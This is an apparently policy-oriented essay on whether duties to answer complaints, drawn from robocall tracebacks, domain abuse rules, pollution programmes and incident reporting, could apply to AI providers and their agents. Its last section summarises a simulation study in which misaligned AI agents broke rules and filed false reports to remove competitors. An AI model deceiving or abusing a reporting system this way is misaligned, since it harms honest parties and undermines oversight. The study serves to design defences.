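| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers identified in tracebacks | 699 | 714 |
| Carriers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
| Completed tracebacks in which the originating carrier warned or cut off the caller | 84% | 69% |

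The number of carriers that repeatedly ignored requests fell by 18%, leaving about one for every nine carriers identified. This is a modest improvement for a legal duty, though the figures do not show whether the other carriers answered faster. A typical traced call in 2024 passed through five companies, so a traceback could take almost five days even if all of them met the deadline.

The share of callers who faced a warning or lost their service fell. That may not be a trend, since *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (Rupy, 2026) quotes a figure of nearly 70% for 2022. But the drop does suggest that a deadline for answering a question does little to make a company act on the answer. In about 7% of the tracebacks completed in 2024, carriers said that criminals had taken over an innocent customer's system. The group also noticed more carriers claiming that they could not find the call in their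 records, which can stop a traceback.

### The threat of disconnection

Since 2021 the FCC has kept a Robocall Mitigation Database, in which carriers describe how they prevent illegal calls. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) counts more than 11,000 filings. Carriers may not accept calls directly from a company missing from the database, so removal disconnects it from the American phone network.

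Disconnection is a more believable threat than a fine because other carriers enforce it, and it doesn't depend on finding the offender's money. In 2024 the FCC imposed a $6 million penalty on Steve Kramer, whose robocalls imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire. But the government collected no penalties that year for violations of the robocall law, and the FCC had referred ten unpaid penalties to the Justice Department since 2018.

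The FCC has used this power on a large scale, mostly against companies with faulty paperwork. In December 2024 it told 2,411 carriers to correct their filings or explain why they should stay in the database. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Bars More Than 1,200 Providers for Robocall Rule Violations* reports that the FCC removed more than 1,200 of them in August 2025, so about half lost their access eight months after the warning. The FCC (2026) reports that it removed 14 more in September 2026 and gave other carriers two days to start blocking them. Some of these companies may have carried few illegal calls, so the removals are better evidence of the FCC's willingness to disconnect carriers than of how many robocalls it stopped.

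When a carrier transmits illegal calls, the FCC has to send a notice, then an initial order, then a final order that gives other carriers another 30 days to stop accepting that carrier's traffic. Veriwave Telco did not respond to a notice about tax-relief robocalls in April 2024, and the FCC issued its initial order three months later. An agent flooding a website would do most of its damage long before such a procedure ended.

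The FCC can move faster when it addresses the whole industry. In 2021 one operation made more than five billion robocalls about car warranties in three months. Rupy, a telecoms lawyer who helped develop the Industry Traceback Group, says these calls fell by 80% within 24 hours after the FCC told all American carriers to act against them. It is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden fall, but Rupy chose this example to argue that enforcement works, and there were surely less successful cases.

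### Why the number of robocalls stayed high

YouMail estimates that Americans received 50 to 55 billion robocalls in each of the five years to 2025 (Telecompetitor, *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*). The total then fell slightly, to 48.7 billion in the 12 months to June 2026, the lowest since 2022, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026). *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025), a technical paper on caller authentication, concludes that existing defences have "largely failed to deter these attacks".

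These totals understate the rules' effect because they include lawful calls. In October 2025, 55% of robocalls were unwanted, according to Telecompetitor's *Another monthly drop in robocalls* (2025). Joshua Bercu, who runs the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress in *Prepared Testimony of Joshua M. Bercu* (2025) that scam robocalls had fallen by about half since March 2021, and that robocall complaints to the Federal Trade Commission had fallen by more than 70% from their earlier level.

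The FCC's complaint figures show a smaller improvement. Between 2020 and 2024, complaints about faked caller IDs fell by 46%, but complaints in the category that covers recorded and automated calls fell by only 14%. People may also have stopped complaining because they no longer answer calls from unknown numbers.

Disconnecting carriers has limited effect because entering the business is cheap. The FCC describes carriers with rented servers, online sign-up and virtual offices. They pay less than a cent a minute to reach an American mobile phone, and some companies bill in six-second units, so a million six-second calls would cost less than $1,000. Bercu says fraudsters set up shell companies, abandon them when discovered, and return under new names. In 2024, the group found 275 carriers it had not come across before.

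Fraudsters have also changed their methods. Some hack businesses' phone systems, and others use SIM boxes, which make one operation look like thousands of mobile phone users. Many have moved from mass robocalls to live calls aimed at particular people. Bercu reports that fraud losses grew by 25–30% in 2024, although that figure includes scams that began outside the phone network. The rules have probably made mass robocalling harder without reducing fraud overall. They have also raised fraudsters' costs, because SIM boxes are expensive and usually need someone in the United States to look after them, and the police can arrest that person.

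Digital signatures have not reliably identified the source of phone calls. Under the STIR/SHAKEN system, carriers sign calls to vouch for the caller's number. But a signature can disappear when a call crosses older equipment, and some carriers vouch for callers they should not trust. Lingo Telecom gave Kramer's calls the highest level of assurance even though the number belonged to someone else. In 2024, the company that signed a traced call was the carrier that originated it in only 55% of cases. Agent IDs could have the same weakness if providers issued them without checking their customers.

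### Domain names: a duty in a contract

A phishing site usually needs a domain name, which its operator buys from a registrar. The registrar can later suspend the name, which makes the site unreachable at that address. By then the registrar already has the operator's money, and the victims are not its customers. To sell names with .com and other generic endings, a registrar needs accreditation from ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system.

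Before 2024, registrars already had to investigate reports of abuse, but they could then leave the domain working. Since 5 April 2024, their contracts have required them to take steps to stop or disrupt abuse when the evidence is good. Registries, the companies that run generic domain endings, have a similar duty. The rules cover phishing, malware, networks of infected computers, "pharming" (secretly redirecting visitors to a fake site) and spam used to deliver any of these. Other kinds of fraud can fall outside the rules. When ICANN accused a registrar of failing to investigate reports about nearly 20,000 domains allegedly tied to investment fraud, it had to rely on a different part of the contract.

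The earlier figures below come from ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026) and 2024 statements. The two-year figures come from *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary by the registrar NiceNIC.

| Period from April 2024 | Investigations | Results |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 192 | More than 2,700 domains suspended; 2 formal breach notices |
| First 20 months | 463 | 4 formal breach notices |
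| First 2 years | Nearly 530 | More than 25,000 domains dealt with; 66% of cases led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse |

Fewer than one in 100 investigations led to a formal breach notice. Most ended with the company taking action, so an inquiry from ICANN was often enough. Investigations fell from 32 a month in the first six months to about 19 a month over the next 14 months. This could mean that registrars were complying better, or that fewer people complained to ICANN. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* similarly warns that more cases do not automatically indicate stronger enforcement.

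ICANN's own cases are a small part of the work on complaints. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) says that in April 2026 it received 28,176 complaints about 10,314 domains and suspended 8,160 of those domains. At that rate, it would suspend as many domains in just over three months as ICANN's investigations dealt with in two years. If the new duty made a large difference, it did so by leading registrars to act before ICANN got involved. NiceNIC took an average of two days to respond, but a phishing site may steal most of its passwords on the first day.

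These figures don't show whether phishing became less common or fake sites disappeared sooner. ICANN and the registrars have an interest in showing that the change worked, so measurements by outsiders would be better evidence. Those outsiders would need to measure how long phishing domains stayed online before and after April 2024, and count the domains that nobody reported to the registrar.

The duty comes from a contract rather than a statute, so it applies to accredited registrars in any country without each country having to pass its own law. The heaviest penalty is loss of accreditation, and ICANN does use it. In April 2026 it sent termination notices to eleven registrars that had failed to correct earlier breaches, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026), though these breaches may not have concerned abuse. Phishing victims are not parties to the contract, so they can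 complain to ICANN but normally cannot enforce the duty in court. The contract also does not cover national domain endings such as .uk.

A customer whose domain is suspended can buy another. In 2026 an ICANN policy body proposed requiring registrars to check a customer's other domains once they have good evidence that one is abusive (CADE, *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*). An AI provider could check whether a suspended customer had other accounts. In April 2026 ICANN also presented a plan to look for registrars whose failures do not show up in complaints or audits. Complaints can miss a registrar whose victims do not know where to complain.

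### Infected computers and the companies that connect them

Most spam in the 2000s came from botnets, which are networks of infected computers. An internet access company can identify the customer behind an infected machine, much as an AI provider can identify the account behind an agent. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues measured how many infected machines each company's network contained in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010). They used a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had published or used, so almost all the email it received was spam. About 138 million internet addresses connected to the trap between 2005 and 2008.

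Ten internet companies accounted for around 30% of these addresses, and 50 companies for more than half. Companies with more customers had more infected machines, but large differences remained after allowing for size. The Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010), which summarises a later version of the research, adds that large companies had fewer infections per customer than small ones on average, and that each company's record changed little over time. These stable differences suggest that a company's own practices matter, and they help a regulator decide which companies to question.

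Several countries tried voluntary schemes. Under government pressure, Australia's largest internet companies prepared a code that included contacting infected customers and filtering their connections. Germany paid for a call centre to help people clean their infected computers. In the Netherlands, companies that together held more than 90% of the market signed an agreement to tackle botnets on their networks. They said they already contacted infected customers and sometimes quarantined them, but van Eeten and colleagues found no data on how often they did so.

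The number of customers contacted could be very small. One company with over four million customers told the researchers that it contacted about 1,000 infected customers a month. If only 1% of its customers had an infected machine, contacting all 40,000 of them once would take more than three years at that rate. A company can therefore keep a promise to contact infected customers and still leave nearly all of the infections in place.

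The evidence does not show whether regulation would have done better. Van Eeten and colleagues found only "limited evidence" that public policies on cybersecurity reduced infections, and not all of those policies imposed duties on internet companies. Other researchers had proposed fixed damages for internet companies that were slow to act on requests to remove infected machines. The damages would have given companies a reason to deal with more than a token number of machines, but companies would have had to pay to help with a problem they did not cause. One clear advantage of the American traceback rules over the Dutch agreement is that the law requires the FCC to publish which carriers received requests and did not cooperate, so outsiders can identify them.

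### What makes a complaint effective

Two experiments tested ways of getting an infection removed. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, randomly divided websites that were spreading malicious software into three groups. They sent detailed reports about the first group to those responsible for the sites, including hosting companies, brief reports about the second, and none about the third. Within a day, 32% of the sites with a detailed report were clean, compared with 13% of those without a report. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Brief reports worked about as well as sending nothing.

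The recipients had no legal duty to respond, so good evidence can speed up even a voluntary response. But more than a third of the sites were still infected 16 days after a detailed report. Most victims do not know which details an AI provider needs, so the provider could get better reports by publishing a form that lists them.

The other experiment compared ways of responding once the company has found the customer. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a study, run with an internet company, of 220 customers with devices infected with Mirai, malicious software that attacks equipment such as cameras and routers. The company quarantined some of them in a "walled garden", which restricts a customer's connection and shows them how to fix the problem. It sent others only an email, and a control group received nothing.

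Within two weeks, 92% of the quarantined customers' infections had gone. The emails had no visible effect. In the control group and two comparison networks, 58–74% of infections disappeared without any action, so quarantine perhaps cleared a fifth to a third of the cases. Quarantine is still a good model for the price monitor. The provider could pause the retailer's agent, show the reason when somebody logs in, and restore service once the retailer has set a retry limit. This would work better than an email to an address that nobody reads, and it would harm the retailer less than closing its account.

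The value of a deadline is less certain. Tracebacks became much faster before carriers were required to respond, and ICANN's rules led to suspensions without setting a fixed number of hours. A deadline mainly gives the regulator a simple way to show that a company has failed to act. It therefore works best when there is a record of each request, as in the traceback portal, and when a company that ignores several requests can lose access to the network.

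### Where AI agents differ

A phone call leaves a record at every carrier that handles it, so investigators can usually trace it back as long as each carrier answers them. But the company hosting the price monitor's model never handles the monitor's requests to the API, so no chain of records leads from the API to that company. Investigators would need an agent ID or planted markers to find the company before a duty to respond could help.

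Carriers can also isolate another carrier by refusing its calls. Websites, however, have no database of approved AI providers to check, and nobody has the authority to make them all refuse an agent. Most carriers the FCC removes are small, so few people notice, but disconnecting one of the three main AI providers would disrupt thousands of innocent companies. A regulator could instead stop such a provider from accepting new customers until it dealt with overdue complaints.

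This concentration also has advantages. A regulator could watch three companies far more closely than 11,000 carriers, and a suspended customer would have fewer places to go. But a customer with enough computing power can run a downloadable model without any provider, whereas a phone caller still needs a carrier to connect the call.

It is also easier to decide whether a phone call or domain is abusive than whether an agent's activity is. A recorded call that imitates a bank is plainly fraudulent, and so is a copy of the bank's website. The price monitor sends legitimate requests but far too many, which may break no law and would not meet ICANN's definition of abuse. A duty for AI providers would have to cover harmful accidents as well as crimes, so their staff would more often have to decide how much traffic is too much.

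Privacy would also be harder to protect when tracing agents than when tracing calls, because an AI provider's logs may contain business plans, medical questions or passwords, while a call record shows who called whom and when. American law lets carriers share customer records to protect other people from fraudulent or abusive use of the network, and the Industry Traceback Group relies on that permission. A traceback system for agents could avoid sharing logs by asking the provider only to confirm that it had found the account and stopped the harm. The logs would be available only through a court.

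## Do mandates outperform voluntary programmes in other industries?

The figures for phone companies and domain registrars have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much the rules contributed. The evidence on American chemical plants is better. Since 1987, large manufacturing plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) whether or not they belong to a voluntary scheme, so economists can compare members with non-members.

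### Why the comparison is difficult

Suppose members of a voluntary programme cut their emissions by 10% a year and other companies by 5%. The programme may have caused the difference, or companies that were about to replace old equipment anyway may have joined for the publicity. Economists call the second explanation selection. Selection can also make a programme look worse than it is, for example if companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce and want help.

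Mandates are also hard to judge because governments often pass them after a disaster, when companies are already under pressure to improve. Some of the improvement seen after a law passes may therefore have happened without it. The threat of a law can also push companies outside a voluntary programme to improve, so comparing them with members can understate the threat's effect.

Researchers use several methods to deal with selection:

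- Matching pairs each member with a non-member that looked similar before the scheme began.
- A difference-in-differences study compares how much each group changed, so a lasting difference between the groups does not distort the result.
- A fixed-effects study compares each company with its own earlier record.
- An instrumental-variable study looks for something that makes a company more likely to join but does not directly affect the outcome.

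None of these methods is as reliable as assigning companies to a scheme at random. The chemical studies also measure only what a voluntary scheme added to environmental law, because members and non-members alike had to obey that law. Better statistics could not show how well the scheme would have worked as a replacement for the law.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme all its members had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, so a company could in principle satisfy the waste reduction rule by using less office paper.

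*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. It weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant in a fixed-effects test, but that test estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the study, and few did.

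The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. Progress sped up after Responsible Care began, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables to address selection. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, illustrates the method with Dow Chemical. If local politicians in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow then joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for reasons unrelated to that plant's own pollution, so the plant's later emissions are better evidence of what membership does. The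 method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant.

The published study found that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing almost four years of reductions. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no effect on pollution per employee in most tests and increases of 7–9% in some. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the average member's plant became cleaner.

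Membership in Responsible Care could increase pollution if it reduced the pressure on a company. King and Lenox describe a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless companies look alike. The programme seems to have protected reputations. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. A badge for responsible AI providers could similarly reassure websites without getting more complaints answered.

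The programme may have worked better against accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Matching also showed a benefit, but a much smaller one of 0.66. Companies may have done more to prevent accidents because an explosion can destroy their own plants and injure their own staff, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, a voluntary scheme for AI providers would do more to prevent failures that hurt the provider or its customers than failures that hurt strangers.

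### What outside certification changed

In 2005, the association began requiring every member to pass an audit by an independent firm, with first audits to be completed by the end of 2007. Many people expected this to help. Andrew King, quoted in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, says that the more successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance.

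Two studies found no clear improvement, one in emissions (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*) and the other in accidents (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*).

| Study | Years | Plants | Result for members |
|---|---|---|---|
| King and Lenox | 1987–1996 | 3,606 | Slower improvement in emissions, or no clear difference |
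| Gamper-Rabindran and Finger | 1988–2001 | 3,278 | Emissions 15.9% higher |
| Finger and Gamper-Rabindran | 1988–2001 | 2,963 | 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants |
| Vidovic and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 821 | No clear effect of certification on emissions |
| Li and colleagues | 1996–2010 | 1,136 | No clear effect of certification on accidents |

Vidovic and colleagues explain in a 2013 draft that certification required a company to have a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but not to reach any particular level of emissions, so the audits did not test emissions. An auditor could likewise confirm that an AI provider has a complaints procedure without finding out how long a member of the public waits for an answer.

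Certification also had less left to improve, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988. Audits may work elsewhere. In two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, certified plants cut their pollution more than uncertified ones. The Responsible Care results therefore support auditing outcomes rather than abandoning audits.

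### The 33/50 programme

From 1991, the EPA ran a voluntary programme that asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. They received certificates and favourable publicity, and faced no penalty if they dropped out. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target in 1994.

Researchers disagree about how much of this fall in releases the programme caused. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and found that participants reduced their releases more than non-participants, after allowing for differences between the two groups. But Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied companies in 19 industry groups and attributed the fall to a trend independent of the programme.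 Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, describe the disagreement as one about time effects. If releases were falling everywhere, researchers who do not allow for this can mistake the general decline for a result of the programme.

The 1988 baseline added to the problem because companies could count reductions from before 1991 towards their goals. Some had therefore made progress on paper before they received an invitation.

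The EPA treated a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, and some plants made a separate commitment while others in the same company did not. A later study, Vidovic and Khanna (2011), *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, removed some of the differences between companies by comparing these two groups, using 2,034 plants that belonged to 197 participating companies. Plants that had made a commitment did not reduce their releases any more than the others. This is good evidence that a plant's own commitment changed little, but it cannot rule out that head offices made all their plants cleaner after joining.

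Bi and Khanna (2012) also used plant-level records in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, but concluded the opposite, that participants cut releases significantly faster. An earlier version of that work included plants whose parent companies had never joined, which may explain part of the difference.

Results for other American programmes vary just as much, according to the review *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016). Members of Climate Wise, an EPA greenhouse gas programme, improved for only a year or two. Companies that joined a federal register of greenhouse gas reductions increased their emissions while others cut theirs. State pollution-prevention programmes did better, reducing the average plant's toxic releases by 10–15%. Resources (2007), a magazine on environmental economics, concluded from a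 set of case studies that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking".

Weak goals may be part of the reason. Nicole Darnall, who worked with Stephen Sides to combine the results of nine studies, told EPOnline's *Study* (2008) that some companies take credit for joining a voluntary programme without keeping to its goals, and that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. A company can more easily claim to have kept a promise to answer reports "promptly" than a promise to answer 90% of them within a day.

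### When a regulator is watching

Some of the clearest improvements came from companies that had reason to worry about regulators. In several studies of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 programme, companies that the agency had already inspected were more likely to join and more likely to cut their toxic releases.

In 2007 Ohio's environmental agency invited 100 of the state's largest polluters to join a voluntary programme called Tox-Minus, and 44 accepted. Griffiths and colleagues found that emissions fell significantly among the invited plants, including those that declined. The invitation seems to have shown plants that the state was watching them. Some of the fall may have happened anyway, because plants picked for high emissions in one year often emit less later. The one category that participants cut by more than non-participants was pollution that the Clean Air Act already regulated.

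In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied whether companies keep their promises to police themselves. The EPA reduces penalties for companies that look for, report and correct their own violations. Short and Toffel followed industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Plants were more likely to keep their promises when regulators were closely watching them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they only wanted the threat to go away. Plants with poor compliance records, which most needed self-policing, were also less likely to keep their promises.

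Evidence from workplace safety avoids the selection problem, because California's safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson reported in *Science* in 2012 that injuries at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% compared with similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. They found no sign that the inspections led to job losses. The inspectors were enforcing binding rules, so this is some of the best evidence that mandates work when someone checks compliance.

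A regulator could run a similar experiment on AI providers by checking a random selection of them and comparing their later response times with those of the rest. With only three large providers, though, it would have to randomly select individual complaints or teams instead to get a useful sample.

### Software flaws in federal agencies

The closest parallel to a complaint about an AI agent may be a report of a security flaw. In both cases, an outsider notices a problem in an organisation's system that only the organisation can fix. In September 2020 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ordered civilian federal agencies to publish a policy telling outsiders how to report flaws. Most agencies then had no formal way to receive such reports, and some researchers feared legal action if they sent one.

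Agencies had 180 days to publish the policy and two years to extend it to all their internet-accessible systems. They had to promise not to take legal action against people who looked for flaws in good faith, and to set target times for acknowledging, assessing and resolving reports. They also had to send CISA figures including their median time to a first response.

CISA reported that people had submitted about 1,300 valid flaws through a shared reporting platform by the end of 2022, and that agencies had fixed more than 80% of them. Few manufacturers of internet-connected consumer devices had a legal duty to accept such reports at the time, so they make a useful comparison. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry non-profit, found that about one in ten had a public channel for reporting flaws in 2018, and just over a quarter in 2022. Voluntary adoption was growing, but most manufacturers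 still had no channel years after security experts began recommending one. Britain made a channel compulsory for such products in April 2024.

In November 2021 CISA also ordered federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were known to be using. It publishes a list of these flaws with a deadline for each, initially two weeks for most new ones. Other organisations can follow the list voluntarily. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security, reported in 2024 that federal agencies were over 50% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. Across all the organisations it studied, 60% of fixes came after the deadline.

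Bitsight also found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix a flaw on the list, compared with 621 days for other flaws. That gap is weaker evidence of the order's effect, because the list consists of flaws that attackers are using, which organisations would hurry to fix anyway. Comparing agencies with other organisations is a fairer test, although agencies also get help from CISA, such as scans of their systems.

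CISA cannot fine another agency, but it can report slow agencies to the White House, which controls their budgets and can question their leaders. A private AI provider has no such superior, so the same order might achieve less unless it carried a penalty. But agencies of widely different sizes published a contact and measured response times without much difficulty, and a large AI provider could do both.

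### Why pilots report mistakes and hospital staff often do not

Many incidents have no outside witnesses, so regulators depend on the people involved to report them. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. All 92 people on board died. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the airline whose plane crashed.

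The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

Pilots also have an incentive to report. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still record the violation but normally will not impose a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, and it does not apply to pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others.

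Hospitals have had less success. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department examined 293 cases in which Medicare patients had been harmed in hospital. Staff had reported only 40 of them, or 14%, to the hospital's own incident system. Hospitals investigated 28 of those and changed their policies or practices after five. In most of the unreported cases, staff had not thought the event needed reporting.

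Legal duties did not solve the problem. Medicare already required hospitals to track harm to patients, and about half the states ran their own reporting systems. In a follow-up study, the inspector general estimated that 12% of harmful events nationally met state reporting requirements, but hospitals had reported only 1% of all harmful events to the states. States could rarely tell when a report was missing, so hospitals risked little by not reporting.

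A pilot reports to an independent body and gains protection from a penalty, whereas a nurse usually reports to an employer, gains nothing and may see nothing change. These differences could explain the results. But nobody knows what share of pilots' mistakes reaches NASA. The inspector general's reviewers searched patients' records for unreported harm, and a similar search of flight records might find many unreported errors too. It is therefore safer to conclude only that NASA's system attracts many useful reports, not that pilots report a larger share of their mistakes.

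The retailer in the price monitor example is in a similar position to the pilot. It may discover the flood before anybody complains, but it will hesitate to tell its provider if doing so is likely to get its account suspended. A provider could promise not to suspend a customer who promptly reports an accidental fault and fixes it. As with a legal safe harbour, the promise would do little to encourage reporting if the provider never suspended anyone. Hospitals' experience suggests that the provider would also need to list what counts as an incident, since the retailer may not think of a retry loop as one.

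### Voluntary schemes with the law behind them

The American nuclear industry has combined a voluntary programme with mandatory regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants and presses poor performers to improve. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice passed its assessment to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, called the regulator a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and judged the scheme highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

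The nuclear industry was unusually well suited to such a scheme because it had few companies and regulation limited competition between them. The AI industry also has few large providers, but they compete fiercely. Rivals who punish one another may also break competition law, which is one reason the chemical association relied on gentle pressure. King and Lenox therefore suggest leaving penalties to "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier. SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incident reports, sets out more specific actions than Responsible Care did, but it includes no such outsider.

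The evidence against unenforced voluntary schemes is stronger than the evidence for mandates. Several studies found that members of such schemes did no better than other companies, and a few found that they did worse. The random inspections in California support mandates, as do the federal orders on software flaws, though less conclusively. But state reporting laws for hospitals show that a duty achieves little when nobody can see a breach. A duty to answer outsiders' complaints largely avoids that problem, because complainants can see a breach themselves.

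Voluntary reporting is still useful for revealing what outsiders cannot see, such as near misses and faults that a customer has already corrected. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a regulator would get more from it by closely monitoring the whole industry than by threatening individual companies into joining.

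## When does a duty to respond fail or do harm?

A duty to answer complaints gives strangers some power over a provider's customers. In the price monitor example, a rival shop could report the retailer's agent just to get it suspended, and a provider that fears a fine might suspend the agent without checking. Evidence of how often this happens comes from copyright law and a German hate speech law, although both deal with posts and links rather than agents.

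### False and strategic reports

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, used three simulations to test what happens when AI agents can report one another. In one, agents advertised products on social media and competed for the votes of simulated users. In another, chatbots competed for users, and in the third, fishing companies shared a lake. Each agent received rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and could report others for breaking them. In the simplest version, a single report removed the accused agent, which earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

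Ye and Steinhardt designed half the agents to misbehave. They made some by training a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by telling a model to win at all costs. With some of the second group, they also hinted that the model should abuse the reporting system or told it to.

The badly trained agents broke the rules more often than the well-behaved ones. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, their reports were also false much more often, and well-behaved agents disappeared almost as fast as badly trained ones. In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, perhaps because overfishing hurts everyone who shares the lake, so an honest report also helps the agent that files it.

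To see why agents filed reports, Ye and Steinhardt had a language model label 896 transcripts from the advertising simulation. It used the label "explicit abuse" when an agent's written reasoning linked a report to removing a rival or gaining an advantage, and "suspicious usage" when an agent filed a report in a competitive context without stating such a motive. Badly trained agents received these two labels far more often than well-trained ones. One agent planned to report another "because their product seems to be a direct competitor to mine". Agents don't always write down their motives, so the true rate of abuse may be higher. The model also labelled 341 of the 896 agents as having broken an advertising rule, so there was plenty of real misconduct to report too.

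Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways to make the system harder to abuse. The scores below come from the runs with badly trained agents. A score of 1 means the system removed bad agents no better than random removal would, and higher is better.

| How the system treats a report | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
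| As above, and the system removes anyone whose report fails the check | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| The reporter's record decides how much the report counts | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| As above, with growing penalties for false reports | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Removing everyone whose report failed worked very well when agents had instructions to abuse the system. But it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake, and with badly trained chatbots it did worse than chance. The version with growing penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. It gives each agent a reputation of

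(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*)),

where *v* is the number of its reports that passed the check, *f* is the number that failed, and *k* sets the size of the penalty. A new agent starts at two-thirds, which is just enough for its report to trigger a check without support from anyone else. If *k* is 3, one false report halves its reputation, and it needs six valid reports to get back to two-thirds. After two false reports it needs 18, and after three it needs 36.

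An AI provider could keep similar records on complainants. The API company could then make an honest mistake without losing its right to complain, while a rival that kept inventing incidents would soon get little attention. But this works only if the provider verifies who is complaining. Otherwise, a dishonest reporter can return under a new name with a clean record. The simulations didn't test this, because no new agents joined. Half of the simulated agents were bad, which is probably far too pessimistic for a provider's real complainants.

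People misuse complaints too. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a random sample from over 108 million copyright notices, most of which asked Google to remove search results. They considered nearly 30% of the notices questionable. In about one in 25, the targeted material didn't match the copyrighted work at all. In a separate sample of notices about Google's image search, 70% raised serious questions. One person had sent 53% of that sample, and all of that person's notices were probably invalid. Excluding that person's notices, about 36% raised serious questions.

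A questionable notice may still be justified, since some merely described the material badly. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* also objects that notices to Google are not representative of all notices. Google helped fund the research, although Urban and colleagues say it had no influence on the work. The mistakes still mattered because Google was acting on 97.5% of requests, according to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*.

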